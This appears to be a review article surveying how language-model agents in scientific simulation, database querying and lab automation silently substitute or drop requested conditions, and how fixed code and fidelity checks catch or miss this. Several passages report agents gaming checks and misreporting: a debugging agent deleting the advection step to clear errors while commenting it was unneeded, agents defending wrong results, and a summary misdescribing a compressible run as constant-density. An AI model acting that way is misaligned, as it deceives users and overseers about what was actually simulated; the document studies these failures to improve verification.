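If Claude received the first directive in this form, it violated the directive by leaving out the etching. But according to Chiang and He's appendix, hydrogen's double role appeared only in the literature summary, not as an instruction. It is also unclear whether omitting the (1 − θ) factor violated the third directive, which required a bounded equation but didn't name the factor that should limit growth.

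At Stage 5, Claude followed the transport directive only in part. Conservative transport needs the density in both the advection and diffusion terms, but Claude left it out of the diffusion term. The directive called for conservative transport but wrote out only the advection term. Chiang and He's revised wording gives the whole equation and explicitly forbids div(uY).

Some unstated choices remained in the models that passed every stage. GPT calculated deposition from the pressure of methane, while Claude used its concentration. The two forms are equivalent if the constants are converted consistently, but the accepted models used different constants. By the published rates, Claude's model deposits carbon roughly ten times faster than GPT's. The assistants proposed the etching constants themselves, with no calibration against published data, and a mass balance can't show which model's constants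 are right.

### What the written directives changed

The directives cut the number of prompts needed for Stage 6, the last stage, from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude. Debugging fell from about half of GPT's Stage 6 effort to 15%. Over the whole project, the researcher made 12 major corrections with each assistant without the directives, and between 4 and 6 with them.

Chiang and He also report that the assistants followed a constraint more consistently when the prompt stated it as a requirement than when it appeared as background. Hydrogen etching fits this pattern, if the appendix is right that the prompt mentioned it only as background.

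With the directives, the first input file converged at every stage, up from about 52% for GPT and 85% for Claude. But the half-second coverage also came from a run with directives, and both assistants still defended wrong results when given them. Chiang and He write that the directives prevented all failures of geometry, missing physics and equation form in the stages they covered. However, their own list includes the missing foil, the missing etching and the incomplete diffusion term in runs with directives.

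The comparison has other limits. One person ran every condition on the same problem, so lessons from one run may have helped in another. The same person also classified the failures. The two assistants' working times can't be compared because GPT's include only active time at the keyboard, while Claude's also include waiting for usage limits to reset. The constants for graphene growth are estimates that nobody has calibrated against this reactor.

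GPT also changed version during the run without directives, at what Chiang and He call "Stage 6, Prompt 14". They place the discovery of the wrong velocity at prompt 16, thirteen prompts after it entered the model in Stage 3, which makes sense only if they number prompts from the start of the project. In that case, prompt 14 was the first of Stage 6, and GPT-5.5 handled the whole stage. The change of version could then explain part of the difference that they attribute to the directives.

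The filling-time test has not been tried on a new error. Chiang and He added it after seeing the half-second result, so it is certain to catch that case. *CFD Forge* (2026), an agent system for fluid dynamics, has a similar weakness in one of its three studies. Its developers wanted to distinguish a finished simulation from one in which the flow around a cube had fully developed, but they set the criterion after they had the data. The Stage 3 criterion existed before the run it was meant to check, but it missed the wrong velocity.

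## A carbon dioxide storage simulation with the wrong injection schedule

While developing an agent system for carbon dioxide storage, Taverniers and colleagues asked it to simulate injecting 2 kg of CO₂ per second into an underground rock layer for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The system generated input files that set the rate to 10 or 5 kg/s and continued injection after day 1,460. As with the wrong inlet velocity in the graphene reactor, the mass-balance check could not reveal these errors, and the simulations passed it.

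A day has 86,400 seconds, so the requested total is 2 × 1,460 × 86,400 = 252,288,000 kg.

| Schedule | Injected by day 1,460 | Injected by day 3,650 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg/s, stopping on day 1,460 (requested) | 252 million kg | 252 million kg |
| 5 kg/s without a stop | 631 million kg | 1.58 billion kg |
| 10 kg/s without a stop | 1.26 billion kg | 3.15 billion kg |

The last column assumes that the faulty runs injected until the end, which the paper does not state. If they did, they put 6 or 12 times the specified amount of CO₂ into the rock and had no monitoring period, so they could not show how the gas behaves after injection stops.

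The mass-balance check compares the increase in stored CO₂ with the amount the simulated source injected. Both numbers come from the same simulation, so if the injection rate is five times too high, both are five times too large and still agree.

Taverniers and colleagues don't report where the 10 and the 5 came from. Round numbers like these could come from a retrieved example or from what the language model learned about typical injection rates. The schedule clearly departed from the request, but we can't tell whether the agent fell back on a default.

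### How the system divides the work

The simulator is GEOS, an open-source program for underground flow and rock deformation. It reads an XML input file called a deck. The input language has about 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes, and it changes between releases, so a language model can easily write a plausible deck in obsolete syntax. The system builds and runs a deck in five steps:

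1. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the request and extracts the geometry, fluids, well controls and duration. Fixed code supplies it with current documentation and similar decks.
2. Fixed code builds the parts for which the developers have written rules, such as a source that starts and stops at given times. The model writes the rest.
3. Fixed code repairs structural faults, such as a material defined twice, and converts units. It also calculates values that depend on other values, such as the pressure at each depth.
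4. Fixed code checks the deck, and GEOS runs it.
5. Fixed code checks the results. If a check fails, the system can correct the deck and run it again, at most twice.

The developers fixed the injection schedule by having code, not the model, build it. The model now only has to extract the rate and the dates, and a rule turns them into a timed source.

Five checks surround the run. The last column below shows what each would find in a deck that injects 10 kg/s without a stop.

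| Check | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Does the deck have the structure that GEOS accepts? | No fault |
| Admissibility | Are the values physically and numerically permissible? | No fault in the rate itself |
| Input fidelity | Does the deck agree with the request? | Wrong rate and no stop |
| Physics | Does the computed result obey the physics, including conservation of mass? | Mass balances |
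| Output fidelity | Do the results agree with the request? | Five times too much CO₂ on day 1,460 |

The output check allows the total on day 1,460 to be off by up to 1%, or about 2.5 million kg, and to change by up to the same amount afterwards. A run that injected at the right rate but never stopped would pass on day 1,460 and exceed the tolerance about 15 days later.

The input check is still necessary. A source of 10 kg/s that stops after 292 days injects exactly the requested total and adds nothing after day 1,460, so this run would pass the output check. The error would be caught only by comparing the rate and dates in the input deck with those requested.

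With the new rule, Taverniers and colleagues ran the request five times from start to finish. All five passed, and the largest error in the total was about 160 kg. This confirms that the rule fixes the errors that prompted it.

The checks need the requested numbers in a form that code can read. Here the researchers knew the right total in advance. For a new request, a language model might have to extract the numbers, and if it misread 2 kg/s as 10, a check based on its reading would pass a deck with the same error.

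### Eighty attempts at two flow problems

The researchers used two simpler problems, each lasting 365 simulated days, to measure what each part of the system contributes. In one, a plume of CO₂ already sits in the rock and rises. In the other, one well injects and another produces, both under pressure control. They ran each problem ten times in four configurations and accepted a run only if it finished and passed every check.

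| Configuration | Decks with a valid structure | Accepted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without documentation | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Documentation and example decks added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Structural repairs by fixed code added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Calculated initial state and well controls added | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Documentation solved the syntax problem, but the decks still described the wrong physical situation. The request called for a pressure that rises with depth according to the weight of the brine. For a constant density ρ, the pressure at depth h is

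p = p₀ + ρgh,

where p₀ is the pressure at the top and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The simulated block is 5 km deep. A density of 1,000 kg/m³ gives about 49 MPa at the bottom, while 1,050 kg/m³ gives about 51.6 MPa. GEOS takes the density from its fluid model, so a pressure that ignores this model can easily be wrong by a few megapascals.

Without the calculated values, all ten plume attempts failed to reproduce the requested initial pressure and temperature. In the two-well problem, the injection pressure had to stay below 1.2 times the initial pressure in the rock, and the production pressure had to stay below the initial pressure. Nine attempts broke these limits, and the tenth failed a pressure check before the run. The model struggled to work out numbers that the request implied but didn't state. The paper doesn't list the pressures the model wrote, so they may have been typical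 values or bad estimates.

In a separate test on 20 saved decks with the calculated values in place, the structural repairs raised the number of accepted runs from 9 to 20. The table shows no benefit from these repairs only because its runs failed for another reason.

The comparison puts the language model at a disadvantage because it could not revise a deck after a failed run. The researchers also tested only one model for this task. The code that calculates the initial state probably uses the same method as the check on that state, in which case the two were bound to agree.

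### Two planted defects that passed the physics checks

Taverniers and colleagues also tested what the simulator and the physics checks would miss on their own. They switched off the pre-run checks and planted seven defects, one at a time, in a valid deck for a simulation that includes rock deformation.

Four defects stopped GEOS at the start: a negative stiffness, an impossible Poisson's ratio, a reference to a region that didn't exist, and rock grains softer than the porous rock they form. A porosity of 1.8, which would mean that pores fill 180% of the rock, ran to the end but failed the physics checks. The other two defects passed:

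- **A negative density for the solid rock.** The physics checks read only the density of the fluid. The full system rejects this deck before the run, because no rock has a negative density.
- **A caprock as permeable as the storage layer.** The caprock is the seal that keeps CO₂ underground, so this deck described a site without a seal. Over the simulated period, the results matched those of the valid deck.

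The caprock error is harder to catch because the permeability is a normal value in the wrong place. To find it, a check has to compare each region with the request. The permeability check the paper describes only requires that some value in the deck be within a factor of 12 of the requested one. If a user asks for 100 millidarcies in the storage layer, a value between about 8 and 1,200 anywhere in the deck is enough. The check catches gross unit errors, but it also passes a deck that gives every layer 100 millidarcies.

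Numerical settings can cause a similar problem. In another test, the researchers made the first time step a thousand times longer and switched off a safeguard in the solver. The run passed every physics check, and only a comparison with the original run showed that its results differed by up to 8.6%.

### Repairs that remove a requested feature

When an agent gets an error message, the easiest change may be to delete what the user asked for. Taverniers and colleagues restricted the repairs their system could make after it regenerated an input deck to clear warnings and lost the event that drove the solver.

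If the user supplies the deck, the language model may now propose only a local edit that names the exact attribute or element it changes. It may delete an element only if nothing else refers to it. Fixed code tries the edit on a copy and keeps the old deck if a check fails. In tests, a single edit repaired each of three broken decks. One repaired deck matched the original in all 495 comparisons of pressure, stress and displacement. However, the researchers chose defects they expected the system to handle.

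The protection is weaker for decks that the system generates itself. The model may rewrite these decks, and the code rejects a version that drops a recorded solver type, a required section or all the wells. A repair could therefore apparently remove one of two wells or change 2 kg/s to 10 kg/s, and the fidelity checks would have to catch such changes.

Some requests cannot run without changes to what the user asked for. The tested version of GEOS cannot combine a certain type of well with geological faults that it creates at the start of a run. A simulation with both stops before the first time step, and removing the fault generation clears the error. An agent that aimed only for a run without errors could remove the faults and report success. This system passes the request to a person instead, but it recognises the conflict only because the developers had already found it.

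Wu, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models*, describe a repair that removed part of the physics. Their agents wrote new modules for a fluid simulation library, and one task involved a substance that spreads out while a current carries it along. A debugging agent assigned to fix error messages left out the step that moves the substance with the current, and wrote in a code comment that this equation didn't need it. The script ran without errors, but the peak of the substance stayed in place when it should have moved 50 grid cells. Anyone who read the code could have seen the omission from the comment, but the automatic check only looked for error messages.

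### Conditions that no rule covers

The paper largely supports the objection that this design's fixed rules cover only the conditions somebody foresaw. The developers wrote the schedule rule after they saw the schedule error, and they used both flow problems while building the system. The 20 accepted runs therefore provide little evidence of how the system would handle a request that falls outside the rules. Taverniers and colleagues acknowledge that new physics needs new rules and checks, and that their results don't show that the system can handle unfamiliar problems by itself.

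They do show that experts can extend the rules. For a harder problem with three faults held in place by friction, they added the necessary rules, froze the system and ran the request. The deck worked without repair, and the stored CO₂ came within 0.4 kg of the requested 60 million kg. They also tried the approach on a heat-transfer case in OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid simulation program. The case needs 56 files that are consistent with one another, and the language model failed in all five attempts even with a complete working example. When fixed code supplied the missing files, all five attempts succeeded.

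The researchers also tested whether a second language model could catch contradictions that no rule covers. They prepared 12 valid inputs and 12 copies that each contradicted one explicit requirement in a way the existing checks would miss. The model found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only 1 of the 12 valid inputs and sent the other 11 to a person.

At those rates, if 5 of 100 decks contained such a contradiction, the reviewer would flag about 92 of the 100, including 87 valid ones. The reviewer gave fewer than the 11 approvals the researchers had required, so they left it out of the main system. Twelve pairs are too few to estimate the rates precisely, and a stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4.6 might do better.

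Expert review can also catch odd conditions that no rule covers, but repeating it for every simulation takes a lot of work. In *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent helped develop one injector simulation under engineering review, and the researchers then reused the reviewed setup for 140 different shapes. If the reviewer misses an error in the setup, though, it goes into all 140 simulations.

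### JutulGPT and inherited settings

JutulGPT, which Lie and colleagues built around the reservoir simulator JutulDarcy, is the agent that used its simulator's default compressible fluid without saying so. It asks the user about unclear points or logs its own assumptions, writes the simulation code, runs it and revises it until the simulation finishes.

JutulDarcy completes a run only if the solver converges and the mass-balance errors are small enough. Lie and colleagues therefore treat a completed run as a certificate of physical validity. This standard is stricter than the absence of a crash, but a run with the 10 kg/s schedule would also meet it.

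One of their own examples shows why a completed run is weak evidence that the agent simulated what the user requested. A user asked for two simulations of water pushing oil through rock, one favourable and one unfavourable. The favourable case needs water that is more viscous than the oil, because thinner water tends to flow ahead and leave oil behind. The agent got this backwards in its recorded reasoning, but the code it wrote made water five times as viscous as oil by default, which is the favourable case, and its later explanation was also correct. If the code had followed the reasoning, the labels would have been swapped and both simulations could still have finished.

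The agent also wrote a short, journal-style summary of a larger reservoir model, and another agent rebuilt the simulation from it. The rebuilt version placed the producing wells in a symmetric pattern and gave the rock dome a different shape. This changed the pore volume and therefore the amount of water injected. The summary had left both the well layout and the dome's shape open.

The problem with fluid density was in the wording of the summary. It described the densities of water and oil as constant, although the original model was compressible. The agent may have meant the densities at the surface, but its report, read literally, misdescribed the run, and the second agent followed the report.

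In a later article, *Talking to your simulator*, Lie, Torben and colleagues (2026) argue that better agents will make fewer explicit mistakes but won't automatically inherit fewer hidden assumptions. A default leaves no line of code to inspect, so they want each simulator to log the defaults it applies. They did not measure whether better agents inherit fewer assumptions, and a more careful agent could look up each default before using it. A log would make the defaults easier to check, although someone would still have to compare it with the request.

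### Wrong supports, loads and obstacles

Structural simulations offer some evidence on how often models get supports and loads wrong. *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns engineering drawings into simulations, and scores the resulting scripts for compliance with the intended boundary conditions and loads, with 1 meaning full compliance.

| System | Boundary conditions | Loads |
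|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| VFEAgent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four general models did worse on loads than on boundary conditions. The typical failures the paper describes are scripts that crash or never start the solver, so readers can't tell whether the models used familiar values, left loads out or put forces in the wrong place.

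Despite its perfect score, VFEAgent scored only 0.60 for detecting boundary conditions in a separate test of reading drawings, slightly ahead of GPT-5 at 0.54. VFEAgent converts a drawing into a structured description, then writes the script from that description. If it misreads a simple support as a fixed one, the script can match the description perfectly and still model the wrong beam.

Agents can also put boundary conditions in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues asked for fixed values on the left and top edges of a square and a zero gradient on the other two. In one failed attempt, the agent put the fixed values on the top and bottom. In ten attempts each, o3-mini succeeded three times on this task, while o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The researchers blame weak spatial awareness but didn't test this explanation. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their success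 rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to simulate flow around obstacles in OpenFOAM. The agent must first build a mesh, the grid of small cells on which OpenFOAM solves the equations. With the model MiniMax-M2.1, two of four meshes did not contain the requested obstacle, so any simulation on them would describe a different flow.

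A third request was for a cylinder closer to the top wall of a channel than to the bottom one. The agent reused the mesh from a tutorial with a similar off-centre cylinder without changing the offset or the channel to match the request, so the tutorial's geometry replaced the specified one.

The fourth mesh did show its obstacle, but the agent had built it with a different meshing tool, even though the request said to use only blockMesh. The researchers count this case as the one success, which is reasonable if the user cares only about the flow. If the user wanted a particular type of mesh, perhaps to compare results with earlier work, the agent had replaced a specified condition here too.

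GPT-5.2 produced usable meshes and finished all four simulations. Xiao and colleagues found that agents were good at fixing errors that OpenFOAM reported and much worse at noticing a missing obstacle, which may produce no error message.

### What a 96.4% success rate measures

Agents now score highly on some simulation benchmarks. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Claude Opus 4.6, working as a single agent in Claude Code, solved 106 of 110 cases (96.4%) on FoamBench, a set of OpenFOAM tasks. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FoamBench, reported a best result of 34% on the same 110 cases.

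FoamBench is stricter than many benchmarks because a case has to run and also produce results close to a reference solution. An agent that ignored a requested temperature or speed would often fail. But some large errors still pass. The benchmark adds up the squared differences from the reference, divides by the sum of the squared reference values, and accepts a result of up to 10%. If every velocity is 30% too high, the error is 0.3² = 0.09, or 9%. In a flow whose velocities are proportional to the inlet speed, an agent could therefore use 1.3 m/s in place of 1 m/s and still pass.

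The cases also favour standard settings. Somasekharan and colleagues created all 110 by varying 11 OpenFOAM tutorials, so a setting that a request doesn't mention is usually the same as in the tutorial. Claude scored 80.9% without the tutorials and 96.4% when it had to read the relevant one first.

The instructions behind the 96.4% reflect this. They forbid the agent to change parameters the user has declared, but require it to keep every tutorial value the request doesn't name. In one example, a tutorial has a region with its own preset water depth. The agent must keep that region even if the user asks for uniform initial conditions, on the grounds that "uniform" refers only to the background. That reading may be right for this benchmark, but a user who wanted the same depth everywhere would get the tutorial's setup instead.

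The score comes from a single run of each case, and the agent doesn't do as well on every simulator. It solved only 5 of the 15 problems in FEABench, which uses the commercial program COMSOL and requires a numerical answer within 10% of the target value. On most of the study's other benchmarks, a case can count as a success without any numerical check of the result, so a perfect score could include a channel simulated without its obstacle.

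## Units and query settings lost between programs

Research software is usually a chain of programs, and numbers often pass from one to the next without their units. Search filters can also get lost between programs. In both cases, the agent may have understood the request correctly, and the mistake may not be in anything it wrote.

### A square root taken twice or not at all

Physicists who search for light dark matter usually publish their results as a curve. For each possible mass of the particle, the curve gives the interaction strength, or coupling, above which the experiment has ruled the particle out. A public repository called AxionLimits collects more than 600 of these limits, and a single volunteer does most of the work. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads new papers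 and proposes additions.

For the same physics, papers may plot the coupling g, its square, a decay rate or a lifetime on the vertical axis, and the formula for converting one to another is often in the repository's plotting code and not in the paper. One paper in the test set plots the square of a coupling to electrons, so its values must be converted to square roots before the limit can be added to the others. In an early version of the system, the language model read the values off the figure and a conversion program put them into standard form. Either could take the square root, and if both or neither did, the result was wrong even though the model had read the figure correctly.

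Suppose the true limit is g = 10⁻⁸, so the figure shows g² = 10⁻¹⁶.

| Who takes the root | Reported coupling | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two | 10⁻⁸ | None |
| Both | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 times too high |
| Neither | 10⁻¹⁶ | 100 million times too low |

The missing root is the more harmful mistake because it would lead other physicists to believe that the experiment had ruled out couplings down to 10⁻¹⁶, far below the range it tested.

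Yuan and Ramanathan say that a missing square root and an extra one each cause an error of about eight orders of magnitude. Both figures can't be right for a single curve, because an extra root always causes half as many orders of magnitude of error as a missing one. If the coupling is near 10⁻⁸, a missing root causes an error of about eight orders of magnitude and an extra root about four.

The reading and the conversion formula were both correct, but nothing specified which program had to apply the formula. Both mistakes could have happened without any bias in the model toward familiar conventions.

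### One converter and a range check

The first fix allows only the conversion program, which holds a reviewed list of formulas, to convert the plotted values. The model must now copy those values unchanged and name the quantity on the axis. With this rule, the result for the same paper came within 0.04 orders of magnitude (about 10%) of the curator's curve.

A model can still convert the values without being asked and label them as squared. The second fix therefore compares the values with the range expected for the declared quantity. In the example above, a curve labelled g² should have values near 10⁻¹⁶. If they are near 10⁻⁸, the model has probably taken the root already, so the program doesn't take it again. In one case this check kept a reading within 0.06 orders of magnitude of the curator's curve, when a second root would have moved it by six. The check can't repair a bad reading.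 The reading from another paper that triggered it was still off by 3.4 orders of magnitude because of a separate error.

The range check works here because a very small number is far from its square. Other double conversions are much harder to see. Many limits depend on the density of dark matter near Earth, and papers assume different values for it. The plotting code rescales limits on one type of particle, the dark photon, to a density of 0.45 GeV/cm³. For a paper that assumed 0.3, it multiplies the limit by

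√(0.3 / 0.45) ≈ 0.82.

If a model has already rescaled the curve but still reports a density of 0.3, the code multiplies by 0.82 again and the limit ends up 18% too low. No sensible range check is narrow enough to catch that error, so the only protection is a rule about whether the model or the code does the rescaling. The current instructions tell the model not to rescale the curve and to record the density assumed in the paper.

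Range checks can also introduce errors if software acts on them automatically. The pipeline can restore a missing power of ten, for instance when a paper's GeV has been read as eV. But a correct g² axis can look like the same kind of unit error, so the developers turned off the repair for any curve whose declared quantity needs human review.

Yuan and Ramanathan have since replaced this fixed pipeline as their default with an agent that reads the figure, writes its own conversion code and checks the result against the paper. They count a curve as a success if it covers nearly the same masses as the curator's and at least 90% of the compared values agree within a factor of two. With the model Claude Fable 5, the agent succeeded on 52.6% of the curves they could score, compared with 20.9% for the pipeline. For one paper, the pipeline's output included the equation for converting a decay rate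 into a coupling, but only the agent applied it to the values.

This result doesn't undermine the first fix, because the agent does both the reading and the converting, so there is still only one converter. The comparison is also between whole workflows, so much of the agent's advantage may come from reading figures better. The scoring can also miss a wrong conversion factor, because it puts the extracted curve and the reference through the same list of conversions. An error common to both cancels out, as the wrong injection rate did in the carbon storage mass balance.

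### Unit errors in textbook problems

Strong models rarely get units wrong when they solve textbook problems. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on engineering problems generated from 150 templates. Three experts each read the same 137 wrong answers from four of the models and assigned a cause to each answer. They attributed the error to a slip in calculation in 261 of their 411 judgments, and to a unit in only one.

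The scoring may miss a few unit errors because it accepts a number that matches the reference after multiplication by a standard unit factor, such as that between metres and millimetres. This allows for correct answers given in a different unit, but it could also pass an answer with the wrong unit, which the experts would then not see when reviewing the wrong answers. Such cases are probably few, since experts agreed with 160 of the 166 "correct" verdicts they reviewed.

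*CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on 520 condensed matter physics questions, most of them at graduate level. Unit errors made up less than 2% of the models' mistakes. The true share could be higher, because GPT-4o sorted the mistakes and a separate category for inconsistent notation also covered some misuse of units.

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested models directly on units. It restated the quantities in 1,000 simple word problems in smaller units, but still asked for the answer in the original unit. Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% correct on the original problems to 69.9% on the restated ones. The four other systems scored between 97.1% and 99.9% on the restated problems.

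Of Mistral's 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 cm long, and the question asks for their total length in metres. Mistral multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 cm, then gave the answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. A check that only requires a number followed by a valid unit would accept that answer.

Nearly all of these errors came from two of the four kinds of problem, so 69.9% isn't a general score for unit conversion. Mistral's short replies may also have contributed. Its median reply to the restated problems was 11 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which leaves little room for a conversion step. The Qwen models also ran with their reasoning mode off, but their median replies were 168 to 205 tokens long and they hardly ever got these problems wrong. Atta-Duncan did not test whether Mistral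 would improve if it wrote out more of its working.

### Numbers passed from one program to another

In a textbook problem, a model reads the quantities, converts them and gives the answer. In engineering work, it often has to enter them into a program that requires particular units. If unit errors occur mostly at that step, textbook tests will find few of them even when they are common in practice.

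*Text2Model* (Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. The researchers asked language models to turn descriptions of chemical reactors into Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems. Across 26 descriptions, 113 of GPT-4o's 189 errors involved units. It converted a value wrongly in 50 of them and mixed incompatible units in the equations in the other 63, often because it had written down a conversion factor and then not used it consistently. But the researchers had deliberately varied the units in the descriptions, which textbook problems seldom do, and GPT-4o is an old model. The high share of unit errors may therefore be due as much to the task and the model as to the move from text to code.

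Models can also make mistakes when they continue a calculation that someone else started. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the opening steps of a school maths solution in which the unit changed partway. In one example, a man jogs for 30 minutes on each of 8 days, and the question asks for the total in hours. The partial solution correctly gives the total as 14,400 seconds, so the model must now divide by 3,600 instead of 60. Even mid-sized models lost more than 5% of their accuracy, though with 100 problems per test, that is only a handful of answers.

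Other results fit less well. Mistral turned centimetres into metres within a two-line answer, with no second program involved. When Gull and colleagues offered Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini a Python interpreter, each model's accuracy stayed within five percentage points of its accuracy without one. Both models wrote the code and chose when to run it, so they had the information needed to interpret the numbers going into the interpreter and coming out.

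These cases better fit a narrower explanation, that unit errors seem likely when a number loses its label or when two components could each convert it. Both happen more easily between programs, but the Mistral example shows that a second program isn't necessary. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies changed only which component did the conversion while keeping the model and the problem the same.

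*Typed quantities* address the lost label. They are variables declared as a particular kind of quantity, such as a concentration or a density, with a unit attached. Modelica has such types, and Dymola, a program that runs Modelica models, can use them to report equations that mix incompatible units. GPT-4o mostly declared its variables as plain numbers, without the types those checks need.

A type check doesn't detect a wrong number that has a valid unit. Rupprecht and colleagues also trained a version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B on reactor examples. It used Modelica's types consistently and mixed no units in its equations, but it still made 41 conversion errors on the same 26 descriptions. The molar mass of 12 kg/mol in the graphene simulation would also have passed a type check, because kg/mol is a proper unit for molar mass. A range check would have caught it, since no element has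 a molar mass near that large.

### Search results cut short by a wrapper

A condition can also be lost inside a tool after the agent has passed it on correctly. Agents usually query a scientific database through a wrapper, a small program that translates between the agent and the database's API, the interface that lets other programs query it. ToolUniverse is a collection of such wrappers for scientific tools.

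Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited part of this collection. They counted a silent failure when three things were true:

- the call to the tool appeared to succeed;
- the information it returned was incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise not good enough for the task;
- nothing adequately told the agent or the user about the problem.

The researchers sampled 63 databases and other resources, and used a language model to search the documentation for possible failures and write queries to test them. Two of the researchers then checked by hand the results of the 198 test cases for 15 of the resources, and confirmed 91 as failures. They traced 52 to the API, 25 to the wrapper, and 11 to the underlying resource or the agent's interpretation, and couldn't place the other three.

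The 46% failure rate comes from test cases that targeted suspected weaknesses, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary queries fail, and Singh and colleagues warn against reading it as typical. They also describe their choice of the 15 resources in two ways, once as random and once as based on documented signs of trouble. Many of the failures don't involve lost conditions. Some involve features that the database's website offers but its API doesn't, so an agent could never have used them.

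A condition can get lost between programs, for example, in a search of the Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB), an archive of more than 61,000 molecular and cellular structures. Suppose a researcher asks for all entries that match a broad search term, and 10,000 do.

1. The agent sends the correct search term to the wrapper.
2. The wrapper allows a search to return at most 1,000 rows.
3. The database sends back 1,000 genuine matches.
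4. The agent presents them as the matching entries.

The researcher asked for all the entries and received a tenth of them. Checking individual records would not reveal that any were missing, because each one is a real match. If the researcher then calculates the share of structures with some property, the result depends on which 1,000 the database happened to list first. Singh and colleagues attribute the limit to the wrapper in one place and to the API in another. The effect on the researcher is the same either way, but different people would have to fix it.

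EMDB's search documentation also lists dozens of fields that users can filter on, but the API in the audit handled only simple keyword searches. An agent following the documentation could write the filter the user wanted and send it to an API that can't apply it. If the API returns an error, the agent can tell the user, but if it returns an unfiltered list, the user gets the wrong records even though the agent passed on the right condition.

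Wrappers can drop information on the way back as well. BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, returns scores for how complete and how contaminated each genome is, but the wrapper leaves them out. An agent asked for clean genomes only would have no way to check. In Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, the audit found values without their unit, which could be TPM or FPKM. Both units measure how active a gene is, and they are related by

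TPM = FPKM × 1,000,000 / (sum of FPKM over all genes).

If the FPKM values in a sample add up to 500,000, a gene with an FPKM of 10 has a TPM of 20. An agent that guesses the wrong unit would be off by a factor of two, and both numbers look ordinary.

The agent itself caused some of the lost conditions. When asked to find clinical trials with "FDAAA 801 Violations", it searched for that whole phrase, but the database recognises only "FDAAA 801". The search returned no results, like the searches with unrecognised filter terms in *SilentProbe*.

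The agent in the audit usually told the user when a tool was unavailable or refused access. It often didn't mention that results might have been cut short, perhaps because the tool's response didn't indicate this. Singh and colleagues want tools to declare their unsupported settings in a form that software can read. A tool could also return the filters it actually applied and the total number of matches, so the agent could see that it had 1,000 of 10,000 records.

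The dark matter pipeline already does this for one setting, the language model. Yuan and Ramanathan discovered that the wrong model had been running during one of their benchmarks and nobody had noticed. The pipeline now checks which model is in use before it reads any papers.

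## Laboratory protocols converted into robot instructions

A laboratory robot needs far more detail than a written protocol contains. At the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks working out the steps of one experiment for a robot (PNNL, 2026). Language models now do some of this work. As with the search filters and unit conversions, each condition passes through several programs, the last of which controls how the robot moves liquid.

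### From a sentence to device commands

In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) translate ELISA kit manuals. An ELISA measures how much of a particular protein a sample contains. Antibodies in small wells capture the protein. An enzyme is then attached to it and colours a clear liquid, with more protein producing more colour.

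The translation has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the manual as a structured list and separates the robot's steps from those a person carries out.
2. Fixed code turns each of the robot's steps into device commands.
3. A second language model compares the manual, the list and the commands. If it finds an error, the first model tries again, with at most three attempts in total.

| Written step | Values in the list | Device commands |
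|---|---|---|
| Wash 4 times with 300 µL | 4 repeats, 300 µL | 34 commands that fit tips and move liquid |
| Incubate at room temperature for 2 hours | 20 °C, 7,200 seconds | Move the plate, set 20 °C, wait, move it back |
| Dispense 100 µL of antibody | 100 µL from reservoir 2 | 14 commands |

The model can misread or drop a number when it writes the list. It can also change what a number means. One manual specifies "at least 2 hours" and the resulting list has 2 hours, so a minimum has become a fixed time. The model adds some numbers that the protocol doesn't give, such as the 20 °C for "room temperature". *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gave several models another protocol, and each chose its own value for room temperature, between 22 and 25 °C.

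The fixed code adds almost no errors, and Choi and colleagues trace essentially all the remaining ones to the first step. But the code can't correct a wrong list, so if the list wrongly includes three washes, the robot will wash three times.

### Choices that the scientist left open

*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, May 2026) tested an agent that writes protocols for simulated laboratories. On four colour-mixing requests, the agent produced a correct protocol at the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials (97%). In one failure the protocol was missing a line of code, and in the other the agent mixed colours without first fetching a beaker.

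The researchers nevertheless name assumptions as the main source of error, because the agent often guessed when it could have asked. In a weighing task, it assumed that the balance didn't need zeroing. In the colour-mixing task, it arbitrarily treated the mixing parameters as continuous (any value in a range) or discrete (only certain values). In a crystallization experiment, it optimised only yield, although the original study also optimised purity and the removal of impurities.

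These choices didn't replace any specified condition, because the requests had left them open. The one-sentence weighing request named the vial and its position but didn't mention zeroing. The crystallization request listed three stages but no objectives.

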